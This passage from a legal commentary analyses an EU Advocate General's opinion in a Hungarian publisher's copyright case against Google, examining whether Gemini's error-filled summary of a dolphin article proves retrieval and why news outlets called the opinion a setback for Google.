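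The press publishers' right does not cover this harm, because it gives a publisher no claim to an accurate summary. Authors have somewhat more protection, because the Berne Convention lets them object to distortions of their work that would damage their honour or reputation, but Like Company does not claim any author's rights in the dolphin article.

Other things being equal, the more a chatbot gets wrong about an article, the safer its provider is from a claim under Article 15. This is an odd result, because the publisher might well prefer a faithful retelling, which may infringe, to a summary full of invented details, which probably does not.

 

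That oddity does not justify stretching a right against copying to cover falsehoods, which other laws handle better. Hungarian civil law, for example, protects the reputation of companies as well as individuals. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok made a false statement about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. A reputation claim would be difficult for Like Company, because saying that a local news site reported on a dolphin pool is not very damaging. It would be much easier if the chatbot had falsely said that the site accused the singer of a crime.

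Neither kind of law compensates the site for the lost visit. Szpunar is more optimistic about such losses. In point 233, which Schrepel cites, he suggests that chatbot answers may foster synergy with the press rather than replace it. That could happen if people click through to the sources, but it seems less likely when an answer wrongly describes the source and still satisfies the reader.

### Whether the prompt proves retrieval

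A prompt that names an article does not show whether the chatbot fetched it. A language model can write a plausible summary from the article's subject alone, and this prompt mentioned the site, the singer, the animals and the lake.

Szpunar writes in a heading that the articles have "presumably been used" to answer users' queries. He needs this presumption to explain why the questions about Gemini's answers are relevant to the lawsuit, but it is not a finding of fact, and the invented details weaken it.

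A rough calculation shows how much they could matter. Suppose a court is initially 90% confident that Gemini fetched the article, because the prompt named the site. Suppose also that a chatbot invents this much in 5% of its summaries when it has the article in its input, and in 60% when it doesn't. The court's confidence should then fall to about 43%, as the odds drop from 9:1 to 0.75:1. These percentages are hypothetical, and different ones would give a different result, but such a poor match between the answer and the article could outweigh even a strong initial presumption.

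Gemini may also have fetched a different page. Kozsó had talked about dolphins for two decades, so other outlets could have covered an earlier version of his plan, perhaps including the peninsula and the critics. In that case, Google would be wrong to attribute those details to hallucination, but they would have come from another outlet's reporting rather than Like Company's. The inconsistent pool volume suggests that Gemini made the details up, although a journalist could also have made the arithmetic mistake.

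Like Company could test the current version of Gemini by asking it to summarise an invented article, such as a balatonkornyeke.hu report that the singer plans to bring penguins to the lake. If Gemini produced a confident summary, that would show that a summary alone is weak evidence of retrieval. If it replied that it could find no such article, the presumption would look more reasonable, at least for the current version.

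Even if Like Company proved that Gemini retrieved its article, it would still have to show that Gemini's answer was too close to the article, because Google could generally fetch an openly accessible article without infringing. Proof of retrieval might also help Google, by showing that Gemini had the full text and still did not repeat its wording.

### What could still rescue the claim

The Hungarian court first needs the complete answer and its date. It could use the date to establish which version of the chatbot replied, which safeguards Google had at the time and whether the exchange falls within the claim period. If Like Company typed the prompt itself, as Guadamuz says, it may be able to find the conversation in the account it used. By default, Google deletes these conversations after 18 months, so even one from the last day of the claim period would have been gone by the end of November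 2025 unless someone had saved it or changed the setting.

Like Company's server logs could help show that Gemini retrieved the dolphin article. A request from Google for the article seconds after the user sent the prompt would be strong evidence, but the absence of one would prove little, because Gemini could have used a copy that Google Search had stored earlier. Many website operators also delete their logs within months, and a log cannot show what the chatbot did with the text.

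Repeated prompts are easier to arrange, but the dolphin article is no longer good test material. Its protection under the press publishers' right expired at the end of 2025, so a close retelling today would not infringe that right and would be only indirect evidence of how an older chatbot behaved. Articles from 2025 would be better because they remain protected until the end of 2027, but Like Company would have to extend its claim beyond May 2024 to rely on new infringements.

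Like Company's best chance lies with other articles from the original period. It runs several portals, and its lawyer told the judges that the dolphin answer was just one example. A saved answer that closely followed a column or an interview would help its case much more than new tests of the dolphin prompt. If the company has such answers, it is hard to understand why it chose the dolphin answer as its example.

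If Google's records still exist, they could settle most of the remaining factual questions. They might show which searches the system ran, which pages it received and which passages it put into the model's input. But EU disclosure rules require the claimant to present reasonably available evidence first, and one Gemini answer that seems to fail the comparison may not be enough. Like Company should therefore look for a better example before asking the court to order disclosure.

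Publishers could also get information through a law of the kind that Szpunar accepted in his opinion on the Belgian legislation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he considers that such a law may require a service to provide only the information needed to determine payment. That might include how often a chatbot used a publisher's articles, but it would be less likely to include the chatbot's answers. A publisher needs those answers to prove that they were too close to its articles.

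Like Company probably still has time to improve its case. The European Copyright Society noted that the parties were still defining their dispute when Like Company asked for the reference. Hungarian civil procedure generally gives parties more freedom to change their claims and offer evidence at that stage than later.

### Why news reports called the opinion a setback for Google

On the day of the opinion, Reuters reported that "Google faced a setback." AFP's headline, *Google Gemini May Break Press Copyright Rules* (2026), had a similar emphasis, and Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* took the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. Rijo, by contrast, wrote that the conclusions "cut both ways" and reported that the publisher's own example seemed to fail.

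The Court's press release may explain much of the difference. It sets out when a chatbot can infringe, but doesn't mention the dolphins or the guidance on the Hungarian lawsuit. That guidance comes near the end of the 66-page opinion. Nasz Dziennik published its report at 11.44 on the morning the opinion came out, which left little time to read that far.

It is still reasonable to call the legal principles a "setback" for Google. Google had argued that publishers implicitly consent when they leave articles open, and that a chatbot which predicts words does not copy. Szpunar rejected the first argument and did not treat the second as decisive. If the judges agree with him, publishers across the EU can use his tests against any chatbot that retrieves news, regardless of how Like Company's own claim turns out.

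The financial consequences are less certain. Reuters wrote that a ruling against Google could force it to pay fees and could help struggling online media, whose traffic has fallen as AI summaries replace search results. But the Court of Justice will not order any payment in this case, and Google could avoid many claims by making Gemini's answers shorter and plainer. The opinion also gives little evidence of lost traffic. Schrepel found only one figure behind its statements about the market, a marketing site's statistic on searches that end without a click. Google disputes the figure.

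Google's reaction focused on training, the part of the opinion that suited it best. Google has good reason to care more about the legal principles than about Gemini's answer about dolphins, because it could win in Hungary and still have to change how Gemini summarises the news throughout the EU.
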